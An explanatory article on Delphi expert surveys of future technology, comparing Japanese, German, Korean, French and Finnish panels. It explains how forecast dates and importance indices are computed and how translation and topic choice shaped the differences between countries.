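# Why expert panels in different countries forecast the same technologies differently

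## How expert surveys of future technology work and how they are repeated abroad

In a Delphi survey, a group of experts answers the same questions two or more times, seeing the group's earlier answers before each new round. Governments use these surveys to get rough dates for future technologies, usually 10 to 30 years ahead. Japan has run a very large one about every five years since 1971, with topics ranging from cancer drugs to fishing boats. In the early 1990s, researchers in Germany, France and Korea began putting some or all of Japan's questions to their own experts, which made it possible to compare the countries' forecasts item by item. In the fullest comparison, between Japan and Germany, the average forecast date was the same in both countries, but the dates for particular technologies differed widely.

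### Why governments ask experts for dates

In 1991, forecasters had little data to help them predict technology in 2020. Patent statistics have forecasting power for about five years, and beyond 20 years there is hardly any alternative to specialists' estimates, according to *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa et al., 1994), a joint report by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (ISI).

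Governments want the estimates anyway, because they have to decide how to spend research money. The Japanese government of the late 1960s thought that the country, then catching up with richer industrial nations, lacked a strategic vision for science. Cuhls, a member of the German team, writes in *Shaping the Future* (2016) that the government hoped a shared view of the future would guide industry. Agreement was thus part of the purpose from the start. Still, when NISTEP asked buyers of the report on Japan's fourth survey what they had used, 76 per cent of the 247 who replied named the dates, 60 per cent the topics themselves and 51 per cent the ratings of importance.

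### How a survey runs

Committees first decide what a survey will cover. For Japan's fifth survey, sent out in 1991, NISTEP gathered 30 experts to choose 16 technical fields. Then 13 subcommittees of five to ten people wrote the statements that respondents would judge. Each statement, called a *topic*, is one sentence about a future technology, such as the practical use of a method for recovering helium from air. The final list had 1,149 topics.

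Respondents have no say in the list of topics, which Kuwahara and colleagues consider one of the method's serious problems. The list also reflects the interests of its time. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 岸本 and 富澤 (2025) of NISTEP found 14 topics that mention artificial intelligence in the fifth Japanese survey, none in the ninth (2010) and 44 in the twelfth (2025).

The people who answer a survey are its *panel*, a word that can mean all of a country's respondents or only those in one technical field. NISTEP sent its fifth survey to 3,334 experts in companies, universities and government. Of these, 2,781 replied, and 2,385 also answered the second round. For every topic, respondents first rated their own knowledge as high, medium, low or none, and the analysts ignored the answers of those who ticked "none". This can make a panel much smaller. On one materials topic, 71 Japanese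 experts gave a judgment and 126 did not.

Those who remained said how important the topic was, when it would come true, how sure they were of that date, and whether the work needed international cooperation. They could also name up to two *constraints*, or obstacles they expected to delay the topic. The questionnaire offered eight: technical difficulty, laws and standards, culture, cost, lack of funding, lack of trained people, the way research is organised, and "other". The score for a constraint is the percentage of respondents who ticked it.

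In the second round, the same people get the same questions along with a summary of the group's answers, and they can keep or change their own. Answers are anonymous, so people can change their minds without embarrassment. The answers usually converge. In Japan's tenth survey, the predicted date moved two or three years later on about a fifth of the topics, and the range of answers narrowed on about half, according to Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*.

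It is less clear whether people learn anything from the feedback. Kuwahara and colleagues reviewed the older literature on the method and concluded that group pressure accounts for much of the change in answers. In the few studies that added a third or fourth round, some dissenters dropped out and others gave in against their convictions to end the questions. Nearly all the gain in accuracy had come between the first and second rounds, so the Japanese and German teams stopped at two.

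Each national panel sees only its own first-round answers, so the feedback draws Japanese and German experts towards the middle of their own panel's answers. Opinions within each panel converge, but the gap between the panels may stay the same, which would make it look more certain than it did after one round. The German team hurried to finish its second round before NISTEP published its results in English, so that the German experts would not know the Japanese answers.

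### Four stages of a technology

A forecast date means little unless the topic states what has to happen by then. The Japanese committees built nearly every topic around one of four keywords, each naming a stage between basic science and daily life.

| Stage | What has to happen | Number of topics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elucidation | Scientists explain a principle or phenomenon | 87 | How Alzheimer's disease begins |
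| Development | Engineers reach a technical goal, such as a first prototype | 344 | Refining rare metals by laser separation |
| Practical use | A first economically acceptable version goes into use | 476 | Recovering helium from air |
| Widespread use | The technology becomes common | 239 | Office work done at home |

The Japanese and German surveys share 1,146 topics. A technology can be technically ready years before it is in general use. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that experts in Japan's ninth survey expected cheap, large, thin-film solar cells with an efficiency of 20 per cent to be technically ready by 2019 and in general use by 2027. Two panels that agreed about solar cells could therefore give dates eight years apart if one gave the date for technical readiness and the other for general use. The date also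 depends on the place the question covers. In its 2019 survey, NISTEP asked when each technology would first become technically feasible anywhere in the world, Japan included.

### From ticked boxes to a year

Respondents in the fifth survey ticked one of six five-year blocks between 1991 and 2020, "not by 2020", or "do not know". A topic's *realisation year* is the panel's median, the year by which half of the panel expects the topic to have come true. Because respondents chose blocks rather than single years, the analysts had to estimate where the median lies within its block.

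Suppose that 100 experts answer as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Block | Experts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | 10 | 10 |
| 1996–2000 | 25 | 35 |
| 2001–2005 | 30 | 65 |
| 2006–2010 | 15 | 80 |
| 2011–2015 | 10 | 90 |
| 2016–2020 | 5 | 95 |
| Not by 2020 (counted as 2021–2025) | 5 | 100 |

Line the experts up from the earliest answer to the latest. The middle of the line is position (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. By the end of 2000 the running total is 35, and by the end of 2005 it is 65, so the middle falls in the block 2001–2005, 15.5 places into it. Kuwahara and colleagues assume that the 30 people in that block spread themselves evenly over its five years, which cuts the block into 31 equal gaps. The realisation year is then

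2000 + 5 × (50.5 − 35)/31 = 2002.5.

The general formula is

year = 1990 + 5 × (i − 1) + 5 × (X − m)/(n + 1),

where X is the position in the line, i the number of the block in which it falls, m the number of experts in all earlier blocks and n the number in the block itself.

The same formula gives the quartiles, the points a quarter and three quarters of the way along the line. With 100 experts these are positions 25.75 and 75.25, which give 1998.0 and 2008.2. The middle half of the panel's answers lies between these two dates, and the distance between them, here 10.2 years, is the *spread*. Kuwahara and colleagues call it "time variance", though it is a range in years, not a variance in the statistical sense.

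The decimal in 2002.5 suggests more precision than the answers contain, since no respondent gave an answer more precise than "2001 to 2005". But the median is fairly stable. If five of the 30 experts who chose that block had chosen the previous one, the median would have moved by only half a year, to 2002.0.

Analysts convert experts' ratings of a technology's importance into an *importance index* from 0 to 100. They give four points to each answer of "high", two to "medium", one to "low" and none to "unnecessary", then express the total as a percentage of the maximum possible. If 40 of 100 experts say "high", 30 "medium", 20 "low" and 10 "unnecessary", the total is 160 + 60 + 20 = 240 out of 400, so the index is 60. Because "high" earns twice as many points as "medium", a panel that unanimously says "medium" scores only 50. Experts who habitually avoid the top answer therefore lower the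 index sharply, whatever they think of the technology.

### What the dates are worth

Japan has run its surveys for long enough that experts can check the early ones against what happened. Yokoo reports that in about 2009 they reviewed the first five and judged that around 70 per cent of the topics had come true at least in part. This is encouraging, but the reviewers did not compare the expected years with the actual ones, because they often could not say exactly when a technology had arrived. Cuhls objects that if a government reads a forecast and decides to drop a technology, it has used the survey well, but the topic still counts as a miss.

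A survey's median forecast can be too late or too early. Experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015, but they had answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Forecasts for drugs or other measures to stop cancer from spreading were too early. Experts expected them in 1993 when surveyed in 1977, and in 2007 or 2011, depending on the field asked, when surveyed in 1992. Both times, the technology was forecast to be 15 to 20 years away. So when two national panels disagree, both may turn out to be wrong.

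### From RAND to Tokyo, and from Tokyo abroad

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that did much of its early work for the military. In a 1950s study for the Air Force, its researchers used repeated questionnaires to find out which American industries experts thought Soviet planners would target, according to the National Research Council's *Visionary Manufacturing Challenges for 2020* (1998). Kuwahara and colleagues mention an earlier trial, in 1948, that tried to pick the winners of horse races, but nobody recorded the result. Military secrecy kept the method out of print until *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described it. The method was designed to keep experts' judgements independent of one another. A photograph published with INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi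 Experiment* shows participants in one RAND experiment sitting in separate cubicles.

Japan's Science and Technology Agency took over the idea and greatly expanded it. Its first survey, in 1970 and 1971, had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents. Two years later, the oil crisis discredited forecasting in most countries because forecasters had not seen it coming. Cuhls writes that the Japanese instead concluded that, with the future so unpredictable, they needed to update their picture of it regularly. Japan still repeats the survey, and the twelfth asked about some 836 topics with a horizon of 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to take part, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024).

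Germany adopted the method late, when reunification had strained the budget and global competition was growing. The research ministry wanted a longer-term view of where to spend its money, but it had to avoid anything that resembled East German central planning, as Cuhls recalls in *Development and Perspectives of Foresight in Germany*. In 1992 Germany's ISI and Japan's NISTEP agreed to repeat Japan's fifth survey in Germany. According to Breiner, Cuhls and Grupp (1994), the aim was to compare the answers and understand how culture affects judgments about technology. Every comparison of national panels relies on *replicated surveys* like this one, which researchers repeat in another country with the same topics. The German results appeared in August 1993. France ran a similar survey, which the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024), a Japanese think tank, dates to 1994.

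The German team reused Japan's questions partly because it was short of time, and writing topics takes longer than any other part of a Delphi survey. It also wanted to know what Japan was planning, and a Japanese questionnaire was a good way to find out. The decisive reason was that the answers had to be comparable. If the Germans had improved a question, nobody could have told whether a difference in the answers came from the experts or from the new wording. They therefore translated the topics as closely as they could and left out only three, which made no sense in Germany. As a result, the German survey contained many Japanese concerns, such as the automatic sorting of fish on trawlers.

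Korea's planners suspected that a country at a different stage of development needed its own questions, Taeyoung Shin explained in workshop papers published by UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development. They sent blank sheets of paper to about 25,000 experts, asked for ideas and distilled the replies into about 1,200 topics. Only about 300 of these matched Japanese topics, which limited comparison between the two countries. Germany and Japan later tried a compromise. For a smaller survey in the mid-1990s, expert committees from both countries chose the main topics together, and about 30 per cent of the topics in Japan's sixth survey also went to German experts.

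In 1994 STEPI, a Korean institute for science policy, warned that a panel from a single country may be biased by cultural habit, missing information or unconscious nationalism. When a Japanese and a German panel give dates five years apart for the same topic, the gap has five possible causes. The panels may have been asked slightly different questions. They may contain different kinds of expert. One country's industry may be further ahead. The countries' institutions and needs differ, from building law to earthquakes. Any remaining difference may be cultural.

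## What the repeated surveys found

*Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*, by Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara, reports that Japanese and German experts gave similar dates for most technologies but sometimes disagreed sharply about how much a technology matters. It sums up the comparison that NISTEP and Fraunhofer ISI published in April 1994. The way the survey worked explains some, but not all, of the agreement on dates. The disagreement on importance is partly due to who wrote the topics.

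Kuwahara and colleagues compared the second-round answers of 2,385 Japanese and 857 German experts on 1,146 matched topics in 16 fields. Experts answered by field, so some German panels were small. Energy had 146 people, materials 64 and particle physics only 22. The table gives averages over all topics. Its last eight rows show the percentage of experts who named each obstacle.

| Average over all topics | Japan | Germany |
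|---|---|---|
| Realisation year | 2006 | 2006 |
| Spread, in years | 8 | 9 |
| Certainty about the date (0–100) | 37 | 38 |
| Importance index (0–100) | 65 | 59 |
| Need for international cooperation (0–100) | 54 | 61 |
| Technical difficulty | 68% | 49% |
| Cost | 35% | 33% |
| Lack of funding | 29% | 11% |
| Organisation of research | 12% | 13% |
| Lack of trained people | 11% | 1% |
| Laws and standards | 8% | 7% |
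| Culture | 6% | 8% |
| Other | 2% | 6% |

### How close the dates were

The identical average of 2006 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because 2006 is almost exactly in the middle of the answer sheet's range of 1991 to 2020. Two groups who knew nothing about technology and spread their answers evenly over that range would also have averaged within a year or two of 2006.

The figures for individual topics are better evidence. The two dates were less than one year apart on 278 topics (24.3 per cent), less than two years apart on 506 (44.2 per cent) and less than three years apart on 709 (61.9 per cent). The typical gap was therefore a little over two years.

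The Japanese and German forecast dates were less than three years apart for about 60 per cent of the topics, roughly twice the share expected if the German dates were assigned to topics at random. About 45 per cent of the Japanese dates and 38 per cent of the German ones lay between 2003 and 2009. If both sets roughly follow bell curves centred on 2006, with widths that match those percentages, random assignment would leave about 30 per cent of the topics with dates less than three years apart.

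Some of this agreement took little expertise. Both panels gave the earliest average dates to topics about widespread use, followed by practical use, development and finally elucidation. Anyone might guess that a product already on sale will spread before scientists explain how the mind solves problems by intuition. The panels also agreed that communications, construction and marine science would move early, and that energy, life sciences and particle physics would move late. Their average dates for a field differed most in space technology, by less than three years.

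Forecasts varied more among experts within each country than between the two countries' medians. On a typical topic, the middle half of the answers spanned eight years in Japan and nine in Germany. The medians were closer together partly because medians always vary less than individual answers. In both countries, the spread was narrowest in communications (six years in Japan, seven in Germany) and widest in life sciences (ten in both), and it was wider for later forecast dates. How much experts disagree seems to depend mostly on the technology and only slightly on the country.

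The experts were also unsure how precise their forecasts were. A certainty index below 50 means that more of them thought they might be wrong by over five years than thought they could narrow their forecast to less than a five-year block. A two-year gap between the national medians is well within that margin.

### Where the dates differed

On the other 437 topics, 38 per cent of the total, the dates were three or more years apart. The ten largest gaps were all at least 13 years. German experts gave the earlier date on five of these and Japanese experts on the other five, so the equal averages hide large differences in both directions.

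Japanese experts expected "pastures" of seaweed on undeveloped coasts to arrive 16 years earlier than German experts did. The Germans expected systems to manage migratory fish and other marine life in the open sea 16 years earlier than the Japanese did. Japan's panel expected networks of commuter and business ferries in 2005 and Germany's in 2019, which makes sense because Germany has few big cities near the sea. Translation or the small number of German respondents may explain several of the other gaps.

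In some clusters of topics, one country's forecasts were consistently earlier. Kuwahara and colleagues picked out 13 topics on renewable energy and energy saving, and the German date was earlier on every one, often by three to five years. An average over 1,146 topics can hide a cluster like this, even though it would matter most to a ministry planning its energy research.

For the most distant technologies, the agreement comes partly from how the analysts counted answers. Six topics, including fusion reactors and the storage of antimatter, appear on both countries' lists of the ten technologies expected latest. The analysts counted "not by 2020" as 2021–2025, so whenever more than half of each panel chose that answer, both medians fell in that period, even if the Germans expected the technology in 2030 and the Japanese expected it never to arrive.

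In the first round, German experts generally forecast dates a few years earlier than Japanese experts did. In the second, the two sets of dates moved closer together, although neither group had seen the other's answers. Kuwahara and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does not depend much on national influences.

This result is odd because feedback should only have drawn each panel towards its own middle. About a fifth of the German respondents dropped out between the rounds, which may have shifted the German medians. Or the German optimists may have been less sure of themselves and given way. Researchers who had stopped after one round would have reported that Germans were more optimistic than the Japanese.

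### How far importance diverged

The averages of 65 and 59 on the importance index are fairly close. The index falls by six points if 12 experts in every 100 choose "medium" instead of "high". Topics that scored high in one country generally scored high in the other. Both panels put the environment, life sciences and medicine at the top and rated culture and lifestyles low. Nine of the ten topics that the Germans rated highest also scored high in Japan. The exception was buildings that supply their own energy, which scored 68 there.

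The disagreement shows up on single topics, above all those about fishing and the sea:

| Topic | Importance in Japan | Importance in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Seaweed "pastures" on undeveloped coasts | 66 | 15 |
| Steering shoals so that boats catch only the fish they want | 60 | 9 |
| Fishing boats that find, catch, sort and store fish automatically | 57 | 13 |

The widest gap was over robots for homes and hospitals. The German experts gave them a very low score, and several wrote that they did not want machines to nurse them. Japanese hospitals were severely short of staff, and many Japanese experts thought of robots that would lift patients or clean rooms.

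The Japanese score was higher than the German score in nearly all the large gaps, including the ten widest. The German score was never more than 38 points higher. Kuwahara and colleagues suspect that this is because Japanese committees wrote the list. A Japanese committee would be unlikely to include a topic it thought pointless, so the Japanese scores fall in a narrow range. The German experts had not chosen the topics, and they gave more of them very high or very low scores. A list written in Germany might have produced gaps in the opposite direction.

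It is therefore hard to say that the panels agreed more on dates than on importance. Gaps in dates are measured in years and gaps in importance in index points, so they can't be compared directly. Kuwahara and colleagues counted how many topics fell within a given distance for dates, but for importance they show a scatter plot instead. The largest gaps were about equally large relative to their scales, since 16 years is nearly half of the 35 years that the analysts allowed for and 51 points is half of the importance scale. The main evidence for closer agreement on dates is that the averages were identical, while those for importance were six points apart.

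Even apart from extreme cases, German experts rated technologies as less important the later they expected them to arrive, while Japanese ratings stayed about level for everything expected before 2020. So the two panels could agree that a technology would arrive in 2015 and still differ on its importance. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that Japanese experts put more weight on long-term visions, even vague ones.

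### Does news of research explain the agreement?

Kuwahara and colleagues think that panels in different countries forecast similar dates because news of research spreads quickly across borders. Experts can follow progress abroad even when their own country does no work in the field. They argue that judgments of importance differ because they depend on the state of a country's science, its economy and its history. On this view, a German and a Japanese scientist can read the same papers about a new fishing method and agree on when it will work, but disagree about its importance because Japan depends more on fish.

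The explanation fits topics about whether something can be done at all, but it fits less well for topics about everyday use. German experts probably had German coasts in mind, where nobody wanted seaweed, when they dated the seaweed pastures 16 years later than the Japanese experts did. A lack of news from Japan did not cause the gap. National needs can thus affect the forecast date as well as the importance rating, and the questionnaire often let the experts decide which country they were answering for.

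The panels also agreed on dates but disagreed about obstacles. Both expected scientists to explain how the human brain makes decisions after 2020, but 70 per cent of the German experts named culture as an obstacle, compared with 3 per cent of the Japanese. Across all topics, 68 per cent of Japanese experts named technical difficulty, compared with 49 per cent of Germans. This difference looks like a serious problem for the explanation, since people who follow the same research should see the same technical problems. Kuwahara and colleagues say they do not know why the Germans played down technical obstacles.

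The Japanese experts may have cited technical difficulty more often partly because they named more obstacles overall. Each expert could name up to two, and for every 100 experts who judged a topic, the Japanese named about 170 obstacles and the Germans about 128. Technical difficulty made up 40 per cent of the Japanese total and 38 per cent of the German one. The remaining differences concern funding and trained people, which depend on national conditions, although the German word for "funding" may have misled some respondents. On this reading, the figures on obstacles support an explanation based on national conditions more than they weaken it.

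The first-round results are harder to explain by shared news. If experts agreed because they had read the same news, they should have agreed before they saw any feedback.

Agreement among the experts does not show that they were well informed. They may have shared a rule of thumb, such as placing anything promising but difficult about 15 years ahead, which in 1991 would have meant answering 2006. Researchers can tell shared knowledge from shared habit only by checking the forecasts against what happened later.

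### The survey that both countries wrote

The Mini-Delphi, the smaller joint survey of the mid-1990s, removed one weakness because Japan and Germany proposed almost equal numbers of topics. It covered solar cells, superconductivity, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, cancer, the brain, waste treatment and climate. The 405 Japanese and 459 German experts began with 120 topics, and their suggestions brought the second round to 132. In that round they also saw typical comments from the first, so they learned some of the reasons behind the answers as well as the numbers.

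The dates were again close. Satoh and colleagues report no large difference on any climate topic and good agreement on nanotechnology, where both panels expected more than 80 per cent of the topics to come true between 2003 and 2010. On cancer, the German experts gave the same dates as the Japanese or earlier ones, with leads of two to four years on new treatments. The gaps that Satoh and colleagues single out are smaller than the largest ones in the earlier survey:

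| Topic | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Household bins that sort all kinds of rubbish | 2013 | 2005 |
| Cleaning heavily polluted soil with microbes | 2010 | 2003 |
| Diagnosis and treatment by tiny devices inside the body | 2013 | 2007 |
| Explaining how the nervous systems of model animals process information | 2013 | 2018 |

The smaller maximum does not prove that writing the topics jointly brought the panels' forecasts closer together, because a list of 132 topics is less likely to contain an extreme gap than a list of 1,146. The most informative topic is the last one in the table, where German respondents commented that their animal protection law would hinder research. The delay they expected was therefore specific to Germany.

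Another case suggests that domestic research experience can influence forecasts as much as news from abroad. Japanese experts gave later dates for computers that recognise pictures or hold a spoken conversation. Satoh and colleagues point out that Japanese researchers had worked for years on recognising handwritten characters and knew how hard such problems were.

German experts now gave higher importance scores than Japanese experts, reversing the earlier result. They scored importance to science at 87 against 81, and importance to the economy at 71 against 63. The reversal counts against the idea that German experts simply give low marks, and it fits the suspicion that Japanese authorship had raised the Japanese scores in the earlier survey. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, because the fields had changed and the new questionnaire asked about several kinds of importance instead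 of one.

The rankings were similar. Both panels thought brain research mattered most for science and artificial intelligence most for the economy, though they differed greatly on the economic importance of cancer and climate research.

The widest average gaps that Satoh and colleagues describe are in how experts rated research conditions at the time. On a scale where 100 means that everyone thinks conditions are good, money and equipment for research scored 49 in Japan and 64 in Germany, and international cooperation scored 49 and 67. The Mini-Delphi confirms that forecast dates were close and shows modest differences in ratings of importance.

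### Korea and France

In *A Comparative Study of Long-Term Technology Forecasts in Korea, Japan and Germany*, Chung and Cho (1998) looked for what was distinctive about the Korean view of future technology. They compared the three countries' experts on how much they knew, when they expected each technology and what obstacles they foresaw, and used importance ratings to study where technology was heading. The abstract gives these aims but not the findings, so it doesn't show whether the pattern seen in Japan and Germany extends to Korea.

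The French survey had a better design for such a comparison because it closely followed the Japanese one, but its results had not yet been published when Satoh and colleagues mentioned it. Neither account shows whether the French or Korean dates were as close to the Japanese dates as the German dates were.

### Finland, a generation later

The most recent of these comparisons is *Foresight for Our Circular Economy Society* (Urashima, Kurogi and colleagues, 2020), which put all 702 topics from Japan's 2019 survey to researchers in Finland. The team had planned to ask only the questions relevant to a circular economy, which reuses materials instead of throwing them away, but its experts concluded that the subject was too complex to leave any out. The Finnish respondents therefore answered every question with the circular economy in mind, unlike the Japanese respondents.

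The questionnaire improved on the older ones by asking both when a technology would first become possible anywhere in the world and when it would come into use in the respondent's own country. If news of research makes experts' forecasts more alike, experts in different countries should agree closely on the first date and differ more on the second.

Finnish experts gave earlier dates than Japanese experts for most topics in agriculture, cities and the environment, while Japanese experts gave earlier dates for many topics in computing and materials. The table shows some of the widest gaps in food, biomass and local communities.

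| Topic | World date, Finland | World date, Japan | Home date, Finland | Home date, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making wood by-products more valuable | 2022 | 2030 | 2026 | 2030 |
| Managing fish stocks with AI and social science | 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Monitoring the food chain to cut waste | 2023 | 2027 | 2026 | 2028 |
| Turning waste food into new products, for example with a 3D printer | 2033 | 2028 | 2036 | 2030 |
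| Breaking down plant fibres with artificial proteins | 2032 | 2030 | 2039 | 2032 |

In these five cases, the average gap is 4.8 years for both the world dates and the home dates. The first topic fits the explanation least well, because the panels' answers were eight years apart even though both were dating the same event, the first time anyone anywhere gets the technology to work.

This result is weak evidence because the five topics are extreme cases and the Finnish panel was small. Of the 14,221 researchers the team emailed, 852 answered the first round and 214 the second, compared with 5,352 respondents in Japan. On some topics only two Finns answered, and Urashima and colleagues call one of their comparisons anecdotal.

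The choice of subjects for closer comparison is also a problem. The Finnish team selected most of them with an index that multiplied global importance, Finnish competence and the date the Finns expected, so the answers it wanted to compare influenced which subjects it compared. This may have favoured subjects the Finns were optimistic about.

The experts' ratings of importance also differed. In Japan, experts tended to call a subject important when they thought their country was good at it. In Finland the relationship was reversed, with a correlation of −0.65 between importance and Finnish competence. Urashima and colleagues do not know whether this reflects the experts' real views or a side effect of the survey.

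Finns rated many food technologies as unimportant, and the team suggests this may be because Finland's food system is already good. An expert who thinks this way scores a technology by how much the country still lacks it. Another might score it by how much the country already depends on it, so the two could give opposite answers about the same successful industry.

The Finnish survey therefore supports the finding that panels in different countries disagree on importance, but not the finding that their dates are close. It is the weakest of the three comparisons with figures, so it cannot overturn the Japanese-German result. But it shows that experts may give different dates even when asked about the same event happening anywhere in the world.

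## How questionnaires and translation create differences

Experts who agree can still give different dates if they read different questions. Suppose a German and a Japanese engineer both know that hydrofoils, boats that rise on underwater wings as they speed up, already exist, and both expect scheduled seaplane services to start in 2006. If the German engineer reads a question about hydrofoils and the Japanese engineer reads one about seaplanes, their dates will be at least ten years apart. Something like this probably happened in the Japanese-German survey.

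While a mistake in the wording of a topic distorts one forecast, a mistake in an answer option can distort all of them, because the same options follow every topic.

### How the German team translated the topics

Specialist translators first translated the Japanese topics into German. They were used to continuous texts, and a list of single sentences gave them little context. Kuwahara and colleagues report that even the best translators could not produce a version that experts in the field would accept. Scientists inside and outside ISI therefore rewrote the drafts. These scientists knew no Japanese and could not tell whether the meaning had changed, so a specialist in Japanese checked the new version by translating it back into Japanese, and adjusted it.

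Some topics were ambiguous even in Japanese. One described a "capsule" that makes people younger while they sleep, which could have been a pill or a sleeping chamber. The team had heard of a Japanese project to build an oxygen-filled chamber for convalescents, so it chose the chamber. We can't tell from the forecast dates whether the Japanese experts pictured a pill instead, because both panels put the topic among the ten with the latest dates.

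The comparison matched 1,146 of the 1,150 Japanese topics. The team dropped one topic about growing hybrid rice on half of Japan's rice land, because Germany grows no rice. It also dropped one that expected organ transplants to become as routine in Japan as in Europe, and one about cosmetics for Japanese skin. The fourth excluded topic went to both panels, but the team left it out of the comparison because a company told NISTEP that it had developed the technology years before.

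The German survey finished before the Japanese results appeared in English, so German experts could not copy the Japanese dates. Kuwahara and colleagues say the two countries could have avoided the language problems by writing the questions together, but the schedule left no time for this.

### Topics that changed their meaning

One topic was about "flying boats" in regular service between cities or to isolated islands. The translators worried that the term was vague and experts might misjudge it, since some kinds of flying boat already existed. They wrote *Tragflächenboote*, the German word for hydrofoils, and added the note "Hydrofoil, Airfoil". The German panel then forecast 1996 and the Japanese panel 2006. Kuwahara and colleagues think the Germans dated the vehicle, which already existed, rather than the regular service. The added note seems to have encouraged this misreading.

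The two panels may have pictured different machines. The same term appears in another topic, about observing the sea, where Kuwahara and colleagues translate it into English as "amphibious aircraft". The German team added no note to that topic, and the two panels gave similar dates. This supports the suspicion that the note caused the gap, but only weakly, because the topics also differ in other ways.

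German experts forecast the management of migratory fish 16 years earlier than Japanese experts did, and the translation of the Japanese word *kanri* may explain the gap. The translators chose *Überwachung*, which means supervision, but *kanri* can also mean active control. Watching fish is easier than controlling them, so the Germans may have been forecasting a simpler task. However, few of them answered, and their dates varied widely, so the gap could also be due to chance.

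Replacing a place name could change what the panel was asked to forecast. The team turned a question about water quality in Tokyo Bay into one about the Rhine, which could take a different amount of time to clean. In another topic, "handwritten Japanese text" became "handwriting". A computer can read handwritten letters more easily than handwritten Japanese characters, so this change would favour earlier forecast dates from the German panel.

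Two panels can interpret a topic differently even when it is translated perfectly. One topic described railcars running at 300 km/h "while still meeting environmental standards". Japanese experts forecast them for 1998 and German experts for 2003. The topic did not specify whose standards applied, so each panel may have assumed its own country's.

#### "Totally loss-free" energy

The Japanese wording of one energy topic described an industrial complex that would use energy with "totally" no loss. The German team saw that this seemed to contradict thermodynamics, under which some energy always ends up as unusable heat. It asked about the wording, learned that the Japanese did mean "totally", and kept it. Some German experts then refused to answer because they thought the topic described perpetual motion, and others ticked "never". Kuwahara and colleagues say the topic was only about avoiding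 every avoidable loss.

The Japanese experts seem to have read it that way. Only 32 per cent of them named technical difficulty as an obstacle, while 69 per cent named cost and 52 per cent named laws and standards. They would hardly have named laws and standards more often than technical difficulty if they had thought they were judging a perpetual-motion machine.

The literal reading could have distorted the German results in either direction. Experts who ticked "never" pushed the date later. When others refused to answer, the remaining answers came from colleagues who read the topic more loosely, which would have pulled the date earlier. The published median does not show which effect was stronger.

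#### The "totally informed society"

Another topic was a prediction that optical computers would lead to a "totally" informed society, in the words of the Japanese text. The German version used the phrase *total informierte Gesellschaft*. The Japanese phrase had no negative connotation, but the German one suggested surveillance and George Orwell's novel *1984* to German experts. They rated the topic less important than the Japanese experts did, and the gap was one of the ten widest in importance ratings. After this, the Japanese team avoided the word "total" in its English edition.

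The topic also combined a type of computer with a type of society, but experts could give only one rating. A German expert who wanted the computer but feared the society could not say so. A research ministry can therefore learn very little from the low score about German interest in optical computing. The score may still reflect a real difference in attitudes to surveillance, which the wording unintentionally brought out.

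### Answer options that did not match

Lack of funding was an obstacle for 29 per cent of Japanese experts, against 11 per cent of Germans. The wording of the German questionnaire may explain part of this gap, because it called the obstacle *Kapitalmangel*, or "shortage of capital". ISI knew that the word might mislead but found no better one. Several German experts commented that Germany had plenty of capital but did not invest it in this kind of research. They therefore ticked "organisation of research", "cost" or "other".

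If many experts did this, those three options should have gained what funding lost. The Germans named fewer obstacles overall, so the fairest comparison is of each obstacle's share of all the obstacles named in each country.

| Share of all obstacles named | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 17% | 9% |
| Cost, organisation of research and "other" | 29% | 41% |
| All four together | 46% | 49% |

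The countries nearly match when the four options are added together. German experts may have had similar worries about money but put them under different headings. The figures could also mean that funding was less of a problem in Germany, which spent more on each researcher than Japan did. The translation therefore probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

German and Japanese experts may have understood "cost" differently when they judged obstacles to basic research. Kuwahara and colleagues define the cost obstacle as difficulty in cutting costs enough to compete in a market. An explanation of how Alzheimer's disease begins has no market price, yet 62 per cent of German experts named cost as an obstacle to finding one, compared with 2 per cent of Japanese experts. Kuwahara and colleagues treat this as a difference in views, but a simpler explanation is that the Germans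 used "cost" to mean that the research would be expensive.

On a topic about a worldwide organisation for training environmental scientists, 50 per cent of German experts named culture as an obstacle and 7 per cent named laws and institutions. Among Japanese experts, 13 per cent named culture and 57 per cent named laws and institutions. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have chosen different options for the same obstacle, the difficulty of getting people from different countries to work together.

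The list of obstacles was also incomplete from a German point of view. German experts ticked "other" about four times as often as Japanese experts, and in their comments they mostly cited a lack of public acceptance, which a list written in Germany would probably have included.

The certainty scales also differed. To claim high certainty, a Japanese expert had to be sure of the date to within about three years, while a German expert only had to be sure to within less than five years. An expert who was sure to within four years would have ticked "high" in Germany and "medium" in Japan. If ten in every 100 experts were in this position, the German index would be five points higher even with both groups equally confident. The German experts may therefore have been slightly less confident than the Japanese, although the average index was 38 in Germany and 37 in Japan.

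Writing questions jointly does not entirely remove the risk that panels will answer different questions. Satoh and colleagues note that in the Mini-Delphi, Japanese experts rated how necessary certain conditions were for a technology, while German experts rated how likely the same conditions were.

### Topics suit the country that writes them

The Japanese committees' choice of topics affected the importance scores of whole fields as well as single technologies. Japanese experts rated agriculture, forestry and fisheries above the average for all fields, while German experts ranked it second from last. About a fifth of the field's topics were about fishing. If these had all scored 12, roughly the German average for the three fishing topics already discussed, and all the others 59, the field would have averaged about 50. The low German score came largely from the number of questions about fishing,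 so it is not good evidence that German experts considered farming unimportant.

The choice of topics also affected how experts rated their own knowledge. Japanese experts' ratings were at least five index points higher than German experts' in life sciences, mineral and water resources, and construction. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest that these fields had more "Japanese-style questions". In construction, for example, the German team mostly approached architects, who then had to answer questions about laboratories on Mars.

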